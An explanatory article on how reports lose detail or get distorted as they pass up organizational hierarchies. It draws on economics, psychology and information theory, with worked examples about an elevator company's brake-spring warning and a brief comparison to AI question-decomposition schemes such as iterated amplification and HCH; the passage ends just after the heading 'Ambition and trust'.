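# Information loss and distortion as reports move up organizational hierarchies

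## What can happen to a report on its way up an organization?

The people who run a large organization see very little of it firsthand. They depend on upward communication, meaning the reports, warnings and proposals that people at lower levels send to those above them. Several people usually handle a message before it reaches the top, and each of them may shorten it, reword it, delay it or drop it. The chief executive may read something that differs a good deal from what somebody on the workshop floor knew. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in companies, armies and government departments. AI researchers met a version of it more recently, when they proposed answering hard questions by splitting them among many copies of an AI system and combining the answers step by step.

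### Why reports have to shrink

If a manager has six subordinates who each spend the week reading, inspecting and talking to people, and all six pass on everything they take in, the manager will need six weeks to absorb one week's work. Even a manager who does nothing but read can keep up only if the reports are, on average, no more than a sixth of what went into them. A company with four levels of management above the workshop floor, and six subordinates to each manager, has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 people on the floor and one chief executive, who can take in less than 0.1% of what those people took in.

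Six is a realistic number of people to report to one manager. In Gallup's 2025 polling data, the median US team has five or six members, according to Allwork.Space's *Managers Are Being Stretched Thin as Average Team Size Jumps to 12* (2026). The average number of people reporting to a manager was 12.1, up from 10.9 a year earlier, but some very large teams raise the average.

A company can reduce how much each manager has to read by giving each manager fewer subordinates, but then it needs more managers and eventually another level. With ten subordinates per manager, a hundred workers need ten supervisors and one head. With five, they need twenty supervisors, four managers above them, and one head. The example comes from *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), which revisits a model that the economist Oliver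 Williamson published in 1967. Williamson argued that the person at the top loses some detail as the company grows either way, because an executive whose day is already full can learn about a new part of the company only by learning less about the old parts.

Shortening a report can help the manager who receives it. Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a management information system should cut the time a manager spends receiving information, not try to deliver everything the manager needs (excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the same essay, quotes Simon's proposal to judge any new unit or computer system by how much information it lets the organization withhold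 from everyone else, a test that a subordinate who forwards everything would fail.

### One warning, four levels

In an invented example, a technician at a company that makes elevators tests forty brake springs from a new supplier and writes a two-page report on 3 March. None of the thirty springs tested at room temperature cracked, but three of the ten tested below freezing did. All forty came from one batch, so other batches might do better or worse. The company has already fitted springs from this batch in an unheated parking garage. The technician recommends fitting no more of them until a second batch has passed. An appendix lists serial numbers and the test machine's settings.

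The team leader cuts the two pages to half a page. The appendix goes, and so does the sentence about the parking garage.

The workshop manager gives the matter one line in a monthly summary: "3 of 40 springs from the new supplier failed testing (one batch only), technician advises a stop." The summary no longer separates the cold tests from the warm tests, and calls both "testing".

The production director then removes the words in brackets, turns the count into a rate, and leaves out any mention of a stop because it sounds bad. The version that goes into the quarterly report reads "teething troubles with the new springs (7.5 percent in testing), which we are monitoring". The chief executive reads it on 21 April, seven weeks after the technician wrote, and the workshop has kept fitting the springs in the meantime.

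Everyone in this chain was filtering, which means passing on some items and leaving out others, for good reasons or bad. The team leader left out the serial numbers, which saved attention without losing anything useful, because they would not have changed anything the chief executive might do. The team leader also left out the parking garage, which mattered because people are riding on those springs in the cold. That omission is information loss, which happens when someone lower down knows something that matters to a decision and it doesn't reach the top. The two omissions look the same on the page, so only a person who knows what the decision is can tell them apart.

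Distortion is a change in a message, intended or not, that leaves its receiver with a false picture. Dropping the caveat "one batch only" is a clear case, because without it the provisional figure of 7.5 percent looks like a settled property of the springs. Such a change can make the news look worse than it is, since the next batch might be flawless. It is a small instance of what the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption, which is passing on conclusions in place of the evidence for them.

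The merged category is harder to classify as loss or distortion. The line "3 of 40 failed" is true but omits the temperature, so the merger begins as a loss. It becomes a distortion two levels up if a chief executive takes 7.5 percent to be the failure rate in every building, even though no one wrote anything false. In the tests, the rate was 30 percent in the cold and zero in the warm.

The director's account of "teething troubles" is a clearer case of distortion, because "monitoring" is much milder than "stop". This kind of distortion is called softening, in which the sender makes bad news milder, vaguer or later than the facts warrant.

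The warning was also delayed by seven weeks. A report can be accurate, but if it arrives after the decision has been made, the delay amounts to a loss. If the director chose the quarterly report to avoid an awkward conversation, the delay was also a form of softening. Yet somebody has to decide which messages go first, and the management researcher George Huber argued in *Organizational Information Systems* (1982) that delay in many cases makes the whole organization more effective. If the director had held the warning for two days to have a second batch tested, the chief executive would have received a better report.

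Huber and Richard Daft distinguish summarizing, which shortens a message but keeps its meaning, from "modification", which changes the meaning. Their chapter appears in Huber (1986), *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*. The distinction is sound, but the person writing the report may not be able to apply it. The workshop manager, for example, would have called that one line a summary. Huber and Daft acknowledge that even a faithful summary can be more ambiguous than the original message. They also found very little empirical research on summarizing, compared with a sizable literature on modification, and suspected this was because successful summarizing makes a less interesting finding. The literature therefore covers distorted reports much more than the ordinary ones that somebody shortened competently.

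The same chapter retells a real case from the Vietnam War in which an order changed as it moved down the hierarchy. In 1967 a US division headquarters ordered that troops must never burn down hamlets. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that Viet Cong fighters were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought there were any. The company commander ordered the troops to burn it down. The prohibition became a command in three steps, as the brigade added a condition, the battalion weakened it and the company commander dropped it. This is a single anecdote that originated with a reporter at the scene, so it can't show how common such chains are.

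### Three causes

The half page that went up the hierarchy is consistent with at least three explanations for why the team leader left out the parking garage.

The team leader may have had twenty other reports to deal with that day and room for five sentences on this one. Such limits on capacity affect the people who relay reports as well as those who read them. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) treated it as a basic condition that decision-makers have limits on their time, on the number of issues they can consider at once and on the data they can absorb about any one problem. Downs also noted a trade-off, which Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* quotes: the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. Huber and Daft cite field research in which overloaded units discarded their lowest priorities or handled everything more slowly.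 Williamson held that some loss would remain even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted, and that it would be worse if they did not.

Or perhaps the team leader had personally approved the work at the garage. The cause is then differing interests, because the sender gains if the receiver doesn't know. Downs built a theory on the assumption that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. He argued that they will therefore inevitably distort what they relay upward, and that in a hierarchy with many levels the people at the top may get a far too optimistic picture. The 1964 paper, however, only lists hypotheses, with the supporting argument cut for length. It explains why to expect softening but doesn't measure how much occurs.

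Important information can also get lost because the sender and receiver know different things about what matters. In this version of the example, the team leader had plenty of time and nothing to hide, but left out the garage because it seemed to be just an address. The team leader did not know that the chief executive was about to sign a contract for elevators at forty open-air railway stations. The chief executive knew about the contract but had never heard of the garage. Huber and Daft describe organizations as sending a message to the units whose work it seems relevant to. This is sensible, but it requires the sender to have a fair idea of what the receiver is working on.

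Huber and Daft divide the sources of distortion into two categories, motives and perception and cognition. Treating capacity and knowledge as separate causes adds a category, but it is useful because the two need different remedies. More time would help an overloaded team leader but not one who has never heard of the railway contract, who would need a two-minute conversation about it. In practice the causes mix, and someone short of space may well choose to cut the embarrassing sentence. Since motives, capacity and knowledge can all lead to the same half page, nobody can identify the cause from the report alone.

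### Questions that split into smaller questions

The AI version of the problem begins with a question rather than a warning. Suppose a city wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. One person could make a snap judgment. Alternatively, that person could hand out three smaller questions and get back three short answers (the answers here are invented):

- Which design is more useful to riders? *Design A, with about 15 percent more trips.*
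- Which costs less in total? *Design B, by about a fifth.*
- Does either carry serious risks? *Design A needs a tunnel through unstable ground.*

The person at the top weighs the three answers and replies to the city. Whoever took the question about cost can split it again, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the streets. The result is a decomposition tree, in which a question divides into subquestions, which can divide further, and the answers combine upward into one answer.

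The transit question and its three branches come from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which introduced iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks too large for a human to judge directly. A person, H, receives a question. H asks the current model, X, a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then answers the original question. X learns to predict the answers that H produces with its help. This makes X a slightly better assistant, so in the next round H can answer slightly harder questions, which X learns from in turn. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of H would have answered, although it need not work through the tree to do so. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks,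 such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a fixed program in place of H. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up messy real questions.

HCH is the same idea without the training. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the title that the recursive acronym stands for, Christiano (2016) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. Nobody could build this, but Christiano offered it as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, while adding that it had plenty of problems.

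This arrangement resembles an organization. The person who answers the city has three sentences to go on and has seen neither the passenger counts nor the ground survey, much as the chief executive has one line about springs. Christiano and colleagues discuss questions about a hundred-page design document when the human sees only small parts at a time, and they compare coordinating copies of X to organizing a team of people. They expect the copies to be easier to coordinate because they don't have to be efficient as long as they help at all, they can work one after another, and nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". People who have thought about such trees disagree about how far that last advantage holds, and about what effects limited capacity and differing knowledge would still have if interests didn't differ.

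## How much is lost when everyone reports honestly?

Even if everyone at the elevator company wanted exactly what the chief executive wants, the chief executive would still read one line about springs. Two pages would still have to shrink to fit a quarterly report, people would still misread and misremember, and the team leader still wouldn't have heard of the railway contract. Economists and psychologists have analyzed this honest kind of loss, some of them with formulas, but they haven't arrived at a general percentage. The amount lost depends heavily on what the person at the top is trying to decide.

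### Conclusions in place of evidence

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) described uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. A manager who receives only the conclusion has little basis for judging whether it is right, and must either trust the sender or ask for the evidence.

The technician saw three of ten springs crack in the cold, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the batch's true failure rate. The warm result, no cracks in thirty springs, is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. If the technician writes "these springs fail in the cold but are fine indoors", the summary is reasonable, but nobody higher up can tell whether the technician tested forty springs or four thousand.

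The damage grows when a manager combines several such conclusions. Suppose a director will approve a project only if the design is sound, the supplier is reliable and the permit will come through. Three subordinates each look into one of these questions, and each is 80 percent sure the answer is yes but reports only "yes". If their judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, but the director sees three favorable reports and approves the project.

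*Humans, Bias, and Communication Phenomena*, a survey of research on how people pass on information, quotes March and Simon's prediction that people will absorb uncertainty closer to the source when the data are complex and the organization lacks adequate language for them. This makes sense because complicated test results mean little to anyone but the technician, who has to interpret them for everyone else. A junior employee may therefore make the most important judgment in the chain before any manager knows that one was needed.

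The same survey quotes Kurke, Weick and Ravlin (1989), who had people pass a story along a chain. Retelling removed "information about beginnings, contingencies, and options" and made events seem certain and inevitable.

### What people do to a message they relay

Experiments of this kind go back to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had each person in a chain reproduce the previous person's version of a story or picture. He called the method serial reproduction. In one series, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, and it became a recognizable cat. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites. Participants were often satisfied that they had dropped only unimportant details. In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint, Williamson used these results as evidence that long hierarchies lose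 information.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reviewed such errors in 1958. His main point was that people fail differently from machines. A listener can hear noise on a telephone line, so they know that something is missing and can ask for a repeat. But a person who has forgotten part of a message fills the gap with something plausible and suppresses details that no longer fit. Campbell wrote that the result can look perfectly usable even after "a total loss of the input message".

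Campbell listed 21 kinds of systematic error. People who relay messages shorten them and tend to lose the middle. They turn differences of degree into either-or categories, pull unusual cases toward the average, and hear what they expected to hear. Campbell thought the most pervasive error was probably making a new message resemble earlier ones. A few of the errors involve a motive, such as pleasing the receiver, but most would affect people with nothing to gain. The list is better as a catalogue than as a theory because, as *Humans, Bias, and Communication Phenomena* points out, it is hard to know in advance whether a given message will suffer from exaggerated contrast or the opposite error, a pull toward the average.

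Bias toward what people expect can do a lot of harm even when each person behaves sensibly. Xu and Griffiths (2008), in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, modeled a chain in which each person reconstructs a half-remembered item by combining the memory with prior expectations. This works well for a single reconstruction, but over a long chain the output comes to reflect people's expectations and hardly depends on the original item.

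Suppose everyone at the elevator company knows that about 2 percent of springs usually fail, and responds to any surprising figure by settling halfway between it and 2 percent. The technician's 30 percent becomes 16 percent after one person, then 9, then 5.5, and 3.75 after the fourth. Each person was right to be a little skeptical, but everyone after the first unknowingly discounted a figure that others had already marked down. If each report had included the original count, three of ten, the last reader could have applied the discount just once.

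In a real chain the loss may be less gradual. F. L. Brissey (1961) showed people a short film called *Hit and Run Driver* and had them write descriptions, which others read and rewrote along chains of five stages. A true-or-false test, with the items weighted by relevance, measured what each person knew. What people retained was on average more relevant than what they lost, so they were summarizing with some skill, but what they lost became more important at successive stages. The average across chains declined smoothly, but many individual chains dropped in sudden steps. One poor description in the middle of an otherwise excellent chain cut the content "markedly and irreversibly".

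### A team with one goal

Even people with perfect memories would lose some information, because paying attention takes time and effort. The standard treatment of this case is Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group of people who share one goal but see different things and make different decisions. Each member i observes a signal yᵢ about the state of the world x and follows a rule for turning that signal into an action aᵢ. The payoff u(a₁, …, aₙ, x) depends on everyone's actions and on the state. All members want it to be as high as possible, so none of them can gain by lying. The problem is to find the rules with the highest expected payoff, given who knows what and the resources it would take to tell each other more.

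An invented example shows where the loss comes from. The elevator company can save $100,000 on its next contract by using the new springs. If the springs are weak in the cold and the contract is for outdoor elevators, the company will instead lose $500,000. The technician knows whether the springs are weak, and the sales manager knows whether the contract is for outdoor elevators. The two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The chief executive decides, and hearing either person out takes time worth $30,000.

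| Reports the chief executive hears | Expected gain before the cost of listening | Cost of listening | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep the old springs) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Technician only | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Technician and sales manager | $75,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |

If the chief executive has to decide in advance whose reports to hear, the best choice is to hear one person. The company will then sometimes reject weak springs for an indoor contract, where they would have been fine, and this costs it $25,000 on average. Information that would have changed the decision never reaches the chief executive, even though everyone is honest and this is the best arrangement that can be set in advance. The chief executive can do better by hearing the technician first and asking about the contract only if the springs are weak. The expected cost of listening is then $45,000, and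 the net gain rises to $30,000.

This result depends on communication being costly. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economic models of hierarchy, explains why. If communication and calculation cost nothing, and the owner can commit to a complete contract with people who don't collude, the owner can do at least as well by collecting everyone's information and making every decision alone, so managers serve no purpose. This follows from a theorem called the revelation principle. Mookherjee adds that theories of costly information processing were still at a fairly early stage and that nobody had yet combined them with theories of incentives.

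### What a short summary can carry

Information theory sets a limit on what any chain of reports can achieve. Let X be the facts, Y a report on them, and Z a summary that someone writes from Y alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much reading Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In words, a summary of a report can't tell its reader more about the facts than the report itself could. The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be added up in either order:

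I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that the summary Z adds for a reader who already has the report Y. It is zero because the writer of Z had only Y to work from. So I(X;Y) minus I(X;Z) equals I(X;Y|Z), which is never negative and measures how much more someone who had read only the summary could learn about X from the report.

Suppose the springs may fail in the cold, in the warm, in both or in neither, with all four outcomes equally likely. A report covering both conditions carries 2 bits of information, while a summary that states only whether any springs failed carries about 0.81 bits. People at higher levels, however skilled, cannot recover the other 1.19 bits from the summary.

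The condition "from Y alone" matters because a manager who has visited the parking garage, or who has a second report from somebody else, can write something better than the report on the desk. Marris and Mueller (1980) proposed a model in which monitoring could make up for errors in transmission. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn rejected it, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their argument is correct for managers who see only the copy, but it doesn't rule out correction by a manager who can check in person.

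All bits also count equally in the inequality, so leaving out the springs' serial numbers counts as a loss. The chief executive needs only the information that helps answer some question, and for certain questions a very short summary keeps all of it. If a company wants to know its total repair bill, each branch can send one number and the head office can add them. To find the largest single bill, each branch can send its largest and the head office can pick the largest of those. Extra levels do no harm as long as everyone copies and calculates correctly.

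Averages take slightly more care to combine. Suppose one branch has 10 elevators with an average age of 30 years and another has 90 with an average age of 10. Averaging the two averages gives 20 years, but the true average is 12. Each branch therefore has to send two numbers, the total age of its elevators and the number of elevators.

Other questions depend on combining details from two branches, and for those a short summary may be useless. In the transit example, suppose the person who studies costs finds that Design B is cheap partly because the operator will close the line for repairs every August. The person who studies riders finds that many of the expected trips come from an August festival. Neither detail seems important to the person who has it, so both leave it out. The head of the tree learns that Design B is cheaper and that Design A has 15 percent more riders. Both answers are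 accurate, but neither reveals that Design B would be closed during the festival. The parking garage and the railway contract were also details that mattered in combination.

Computer scientists call a precise version of this problem set disjointness. Two branches each have a list of suppliers from a directory of n firms, and want to know whether any firm is on both lists. In the worst case they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they can send messages back and forth and accept a small chance of error. So no short report can solve the problem in general, whatever its format. The problem becomes easy if somebody already knows which firm to ask about, because each branch can then answer yes or no.

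### Losses that multiply

Several writers have tried to calculate how loss grows with the number of levels. In a calculation often credited to Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), each official passes on half of what arrives, so after six transfers only 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, remains. Nautilus Institute cites the book's more general proposition that when many officials each condense a message somewhat, the final version will be very different in quality from the original. Downs had made a more cautious claim in 1964, which is easier to defend than a fixed fraction. He wrote that distortions tend to accumulate with the number of levels "under many frequently-encountered conditions".

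Halving the reports at each level, which leaves 1/64 of the material after six transfers, doesn't shorten them enough where each manager has six subordinates. The amount to read would triple at every level, and after six transfers the person at the top would have 3⁶ = 729 weeks of reading for each week of work. Losing 98.4 percent of the material also need not mean losing 98.4 percent of what the person at the top needs, since a single number may be enough.

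Gordon Tullock, another economist who wrote about bureaucracy, compared the process to the children's game of whispering down the lane. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he held that error would "increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. This isn't quite right if the loss rate is fixed. If each person garbles 10 percent of what is still intact, the total garbled after one, two, three and four steps is 10, 19, 27 and 34 percent. The intact part shrinks exponentially, but each step adds less error than the one before.

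The most influential model of this kind is mainly about orders going down. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction, a, of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If each manager has s subordinates and the company has n levels, including the owner at the top and the workers at the bottom, there are sⁿ⁻¹ workers. Only aⁿ⁻¹ of their effort serves the owner's purposes, so useful output is (as)ⁿ⁻¹. Williamson also had reports in mind, since managers further from the workshop floor get poorer data and so give poorer orders. But the model uses a single number for the combined effect, so it can't show how much of the loss happened on the way up. Downs likewise used the term "authority leakage" for orders, and Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* later added "information leakage" for the upward direction.

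To find the best size for a company, let P be the value of one worker's full output after the cost of materials, w a worker's wage, and b the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. In Mookherjee's version of the model, the most profitable number of levels is approximately

n* = 1 + (1/ln a) × [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))].

For a company where a is 0.9, each manager has six subordinates, pay rises by half at each level, and a worker's full output is worth twice the wage, the formula gives 4.3 levels. With four levels there are 216 workers, and 0.9³, or 73 percent, of their effort is useful, so each produces output worth 1.46 times the wage. Each worker costs 1.33 times the wage, including a share of the managers' pay, so the company makes a profit. With five levels there are 1,296 workers, but each produces only 1.31 times the wage and costs slightly more than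 that, so the company loses money.

These results are extremely sensitive to a, the control at each level. If a is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the best number of levels rises from four to eight, and the number of workers from 216 to 279,936. To predict the size of a real company with the formula, one would need a very accurate value for a, which Williamson's model takes as given. Mookherjee notes that the model doesn't explain where the loss comes from.

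Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to make the model more realistic by adding time. They simulated a superior and a completely honest subordinate who exchange questions, answers and orders, each slightly garbled at random. A superior who knows less asks worse questions, gets less useful answers, and so knows even less in the next round. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds. The feedback is plausible, since a chief executive who has never heard of the garage won't ask about it. The inevitable collapse is less convincing, because it did not occur in an earlier version where answer quality was proportional to question quality. The modelers considered this unrealistic and used an exponent of 1.2 to make answer quality fall faster than question quality.

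The best-known reply to Williamson came from Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. They asked why control should decline at all from one level to the next. In their model, as Mookherjee sets it out, people prefer to work less, and a supervisor checks on each of them with some probability. Anyone the supervisor catches idling loses pay for that time. An owner who supervises alone can't expand forever, because with more workers the chance of checking any one of them falls and they work less. But the owner can hire supervisors, pay them the same wage, and check on them just as often as the workers were checked before. The supervisors then work as hard as the workers did, and so does every level the owner adds below. If the arrangement is profitable enough with one level of supervision, the company can repeat it indefinitely and its profits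 grow without limit.

The result depends on workers not knowing when someone will check on them. If they do know, they work only while someone is watching, so an hour of work needs an hour of supervision, which itself needs an hour of supervision, and so on up to the owner. The owner has only so many hours in a week, so in that case the size of the company does have a limit.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that Camacho and White refuted this reply mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee instead presents a proof of it and cites later models, by Datta and by Tsumagari, in which the result still holds under more realistic assumptions. The proof is valid given its assumptions, and the disagreement is over how supervisors' effort affects output. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, a supervisor who slacks off does harm only by checking on people less often. Yingyi Qian (1994) instead multiplied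 the company's output by the effort of every supervisor in the chain. This brings back a limit to size if nobody can work at full effort, but Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why supervisors' effort should affect output directly.

The reply has limited bearing on upward communication. Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report their findings honestly and only have to find out how much of the week somebody worked. Nobody in the model has to condense six reports into one or notice that two branches have related problems. They showed that a long chain of command need not weaken people's effort, but not what happens to a warning about springs as it moves up that chain.

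Some evidence from real organizations also suggests that there is no single loss rate. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, based on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, distinguishes control over what people produce (output control) from control over how they behave (behavior control). Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but behavior control showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depended on local conditions. The hierarchies were the same for both, so the number of levels alone can't explain the difference.

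### Why one step can't stand in for four

In laboratory experiments on upward reporting, people passed on 72 percent of the items they received. Multiplying this rate across several steps assumes that every item has the same chance of being passed on at each step, independently of what happened before, which may not be true. Under that assumption, 0.72⁴, or about 27 percent, of the items would reach the top after four steps.

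Now suppose that 60 percent of the items are of a kind that people always pass on, such as the monthly sales total, and that each of the others has only a 30 percent chance of being passed on at each step. The first step again keeps 72 percent, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. But just over 60 percent of the items still arrive after four steps, because most of the vulnerable items disappear early and most of those that remain are the kind that people always pass on.

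| Step | Arriving if all items are alike | Arriving if 60% are safe | Share of the vulnerable items arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 30% |
| 2 | 52% | 64% | 9% |
| 3 | 37% | 61% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 27% | 60% | 0.8% |

The chief executive can receive more items overall and still be less likely to hear a particular warning. If every item is equally likely to be passed on, a warning about springs has a 27 percent chance of reaching the chief executive. If some items are always passed on and the warning isn't one of them, the chief executive receives more than twice as many items, but the warning's chance falls to 0.8 percent.

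Differences between people also make results vary from chain to chain. Suppose half of all relayers pass on everything and half pass on 44 percent, which again averages 72 percent, and that relayers are assigned to chains at random. After four steps, the average over many chains is still 27 percent, but single chains range from 100 percent down to about 4 percent. This resembles what Brissey saw, with a smooth average and sudden drops in individual chains.

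A second step would help tell these cases apart. If all items are alike, the next person should pass on 72 percent of what survived the first step. If 60 percent of the original items are ones that nobody drops, the next person should pass on about 88 percent, because those items make up most of what survived.

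## How often do subordinates withhold or soften bad news, and why?

Suppose the production director who wrote "teething troubles" had chosen the new supplier and would lose a bonus if the company stopped fitting the springs. The director would then benefit if the chief executive didn't know how bad things were. But the chief executive may know about the bonus and can discount whatever the director writes.

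### What a biased sender can make believable

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced what became the standard economic model of communication between people with different interests. One person, the sender, knows a fact that another, the receiver, needs for a decision. The sender can send any message without penalty. Both want the decision to reflect the fact, but the sender always wants it to lean somewhat to one side, and the receiver knows which way and how far. Crawford and Sobel proved that the receiver then can't rely on exact reports. At best, the sender can indicate which of a few broad categories the fact falls into, and the categories generally become fewer and wider as their interests diverge.

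In a hypothetical case, a fault requires a company to close its elevators for inspection for between 0 and 100 days, with every number equally likely. Only the director knows the number. The chief executive wants to close the elevators for exactly that long, and the director would prefer 10 days fewer. Each of them equally dislikes closures that are, for them, too long or too short by the same number of days.

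If the chief executive took the director's figures at face value, the director would write 50 days when the elevators needed 60. The chief executive would expect this and add ten, so the director would take off twenty, and so on. But the director can report honestly with two rough messages, "serious" if the elevators need more than 70 days and "not serious" if they need fewer. The chief executive orders a closure of 85 days after the first message and 35 after the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the elevators need exactly 70 days, the director would like 60, which is 25 days from either order, so the choice of message doesn't matter. Above 70 the director prefers the longer closure, and below 70 the shorter one. The director therefore has no reason to lie, so the chief executive can believe the message.

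If the director wanted only one day fewer, the chief executive could believe reports that used up to seven categories, but only up to three if the director wanted five days fewer. At 25 days or more, the chief executive can learn nothing from the director.

The milder message covers any need from 0 to 70 days out of a possible 100, so the chief executive orders 35 days of inspection whether the elevators need 5 or 65. The chief executive isn't fooled, and the orders are right on average, so this is information loss without distortion. It also hurts the director, because if the director gave exact figures and the chief executive trusted them, the closures would on average be closer to what the director wants.

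The model leaves out remedies that would help, such as sending somebody to the parking garage or dismissing a director who lied. It also assumes that the chief executive knows about the bonus. One who didn't would make matters worse by taking "teething troubles" literally, which turns the loss of information into a distortion. The model also ignores that many people find it unpleasant to give someone bad news, even if they have no bonus to protect.

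### Reluctance with nothing to gain

In a 1970 experiment described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people withhold bad news. Participants who thought they had come to compare deodorants overheard a message that a man called Glenn Lester should call home immediately about very good news or, in other sessions, very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine participants gave him the full message at once when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. Participants with bad news took longer and more often told him to call home without indicating what kind of news to expect. Both groups felt equally responsible for telling him. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

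According to Vaswani (2014), all but one participant conveyed the message once Lester prompted them. People therefore mostly softened the news by delivering it later and more vaguely. They seldom suppressed it, and a simple question from the receiver undid much of the effect. Some of the gap between good and bad news may also reflect eagerness to share good news. Jayson Dibble and Timothy Levine found in 2010 that both this eagerness and the reluctance to share bad news affect how long people take.

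People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they don't have to face the recipient. For the 1979 paper *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only if the news was important.

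Psychologists disagree about whom the reluctance protects. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give test results to a test-taker who was secretly working with the experimenters. Participants who believed the test-taker could see them were much slower to deliver a bad result than a good one, while those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally fast. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate in order to look considerate.

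*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found more evidence of real concern for the recipient. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's score on an exam that the friend had to pass to graduate on time. On a seven-point scale, the 309 students in the analysis rated their reluctance to share the score at 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Their reluctance did not depend on whether the friend asked in person, by text message or by email. It rose mainly with fear of distressing the friend, and only slightly with fear of blame. But the students were predicting their own feelings, whereas Bond and Anderson timed people's actual behavior.

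The disagreement matters to organizations because, if people soften bad news out of worry about appearances, they should be franker in writing. Sussman and Sproull tested this in *Straight Talk* (1999), where 117 participants delivered good or bad news to someone presented as a student. According to Dibble's summary, those who used email passed on bad news more fully and with less distortion.

Rosen and Tesser deliberately excluded any working relationship between messenger and recipient, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Their experiment shows that some softening occurs even when the recipient isn't the messenger's boss, but it can't show how much more occurs when the recipient is.

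### How much gets through to a supervisor

Two studies from the 1970s had people play subordinates and counted the items of information they passed to their superiors. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) had participants play managers in a personnel department. David Boyles and Harvey Wicker (1977), in a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, ran two experiments using imaginary research and development projects. In both studies, independent judges decided beforehand which items were important. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) compares the results.

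| | O'Reilly and Roberts | Boyles and Wicker, first experiment | Boyles and Wicker, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all items sent up | 73% | 54% | 65% |
| Share of important items sent up | 72% | 63% | 77% |
| Important items as a share of those sent up | not given | 83% | 85% |

The supervisors in these experiments did not receive between 23 and 37 percent of the important items. Barndt also objected that subordinates sent up some unimportant ones, but Boyles and Wicker's participants chose with some skill. Judging by the figures, about 71 percent of the items available to them were important, and they passed on only about a third of the rest. O'Reilly and Roberts's participants passed on important items no more often than items in general, so by this measure they did no better than chance.

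These percentages include every kind of filtering, so a participant who forgot an item counts the same as one who hid it. Participants may also have disagreed with the judges about what was important. The team leader at the elevator company, for example, would have scored badly on the parking garage even without hiding anything.

Role-play has a more general weakness for estimating how often people withhold bad news. Participants face no real consequences if their imaginary project fails, so they lack both the fear that might keep a real employee quiet and the sense of responsibility that might make one speak up. Laboratory studies can't show which influence is stronger. Role-play is better suited to comparisons, such as whether people pass less information up when the experimenter makes an item unfavorable and changes nothing else.

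Surveys that ask people about their own reports cover situations with real stakes, but they rely on candid answers. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers for *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007). They found bias in 60 percent of status reports, and it was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This means about 40 percent of reports looked better than the manager believed and 20 percent looked worse. Managers sometimes have reason to exaggerate bad news, since making a project look harder than it is can help them get a later deadline or a bigger budget.

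### Ambition and trust

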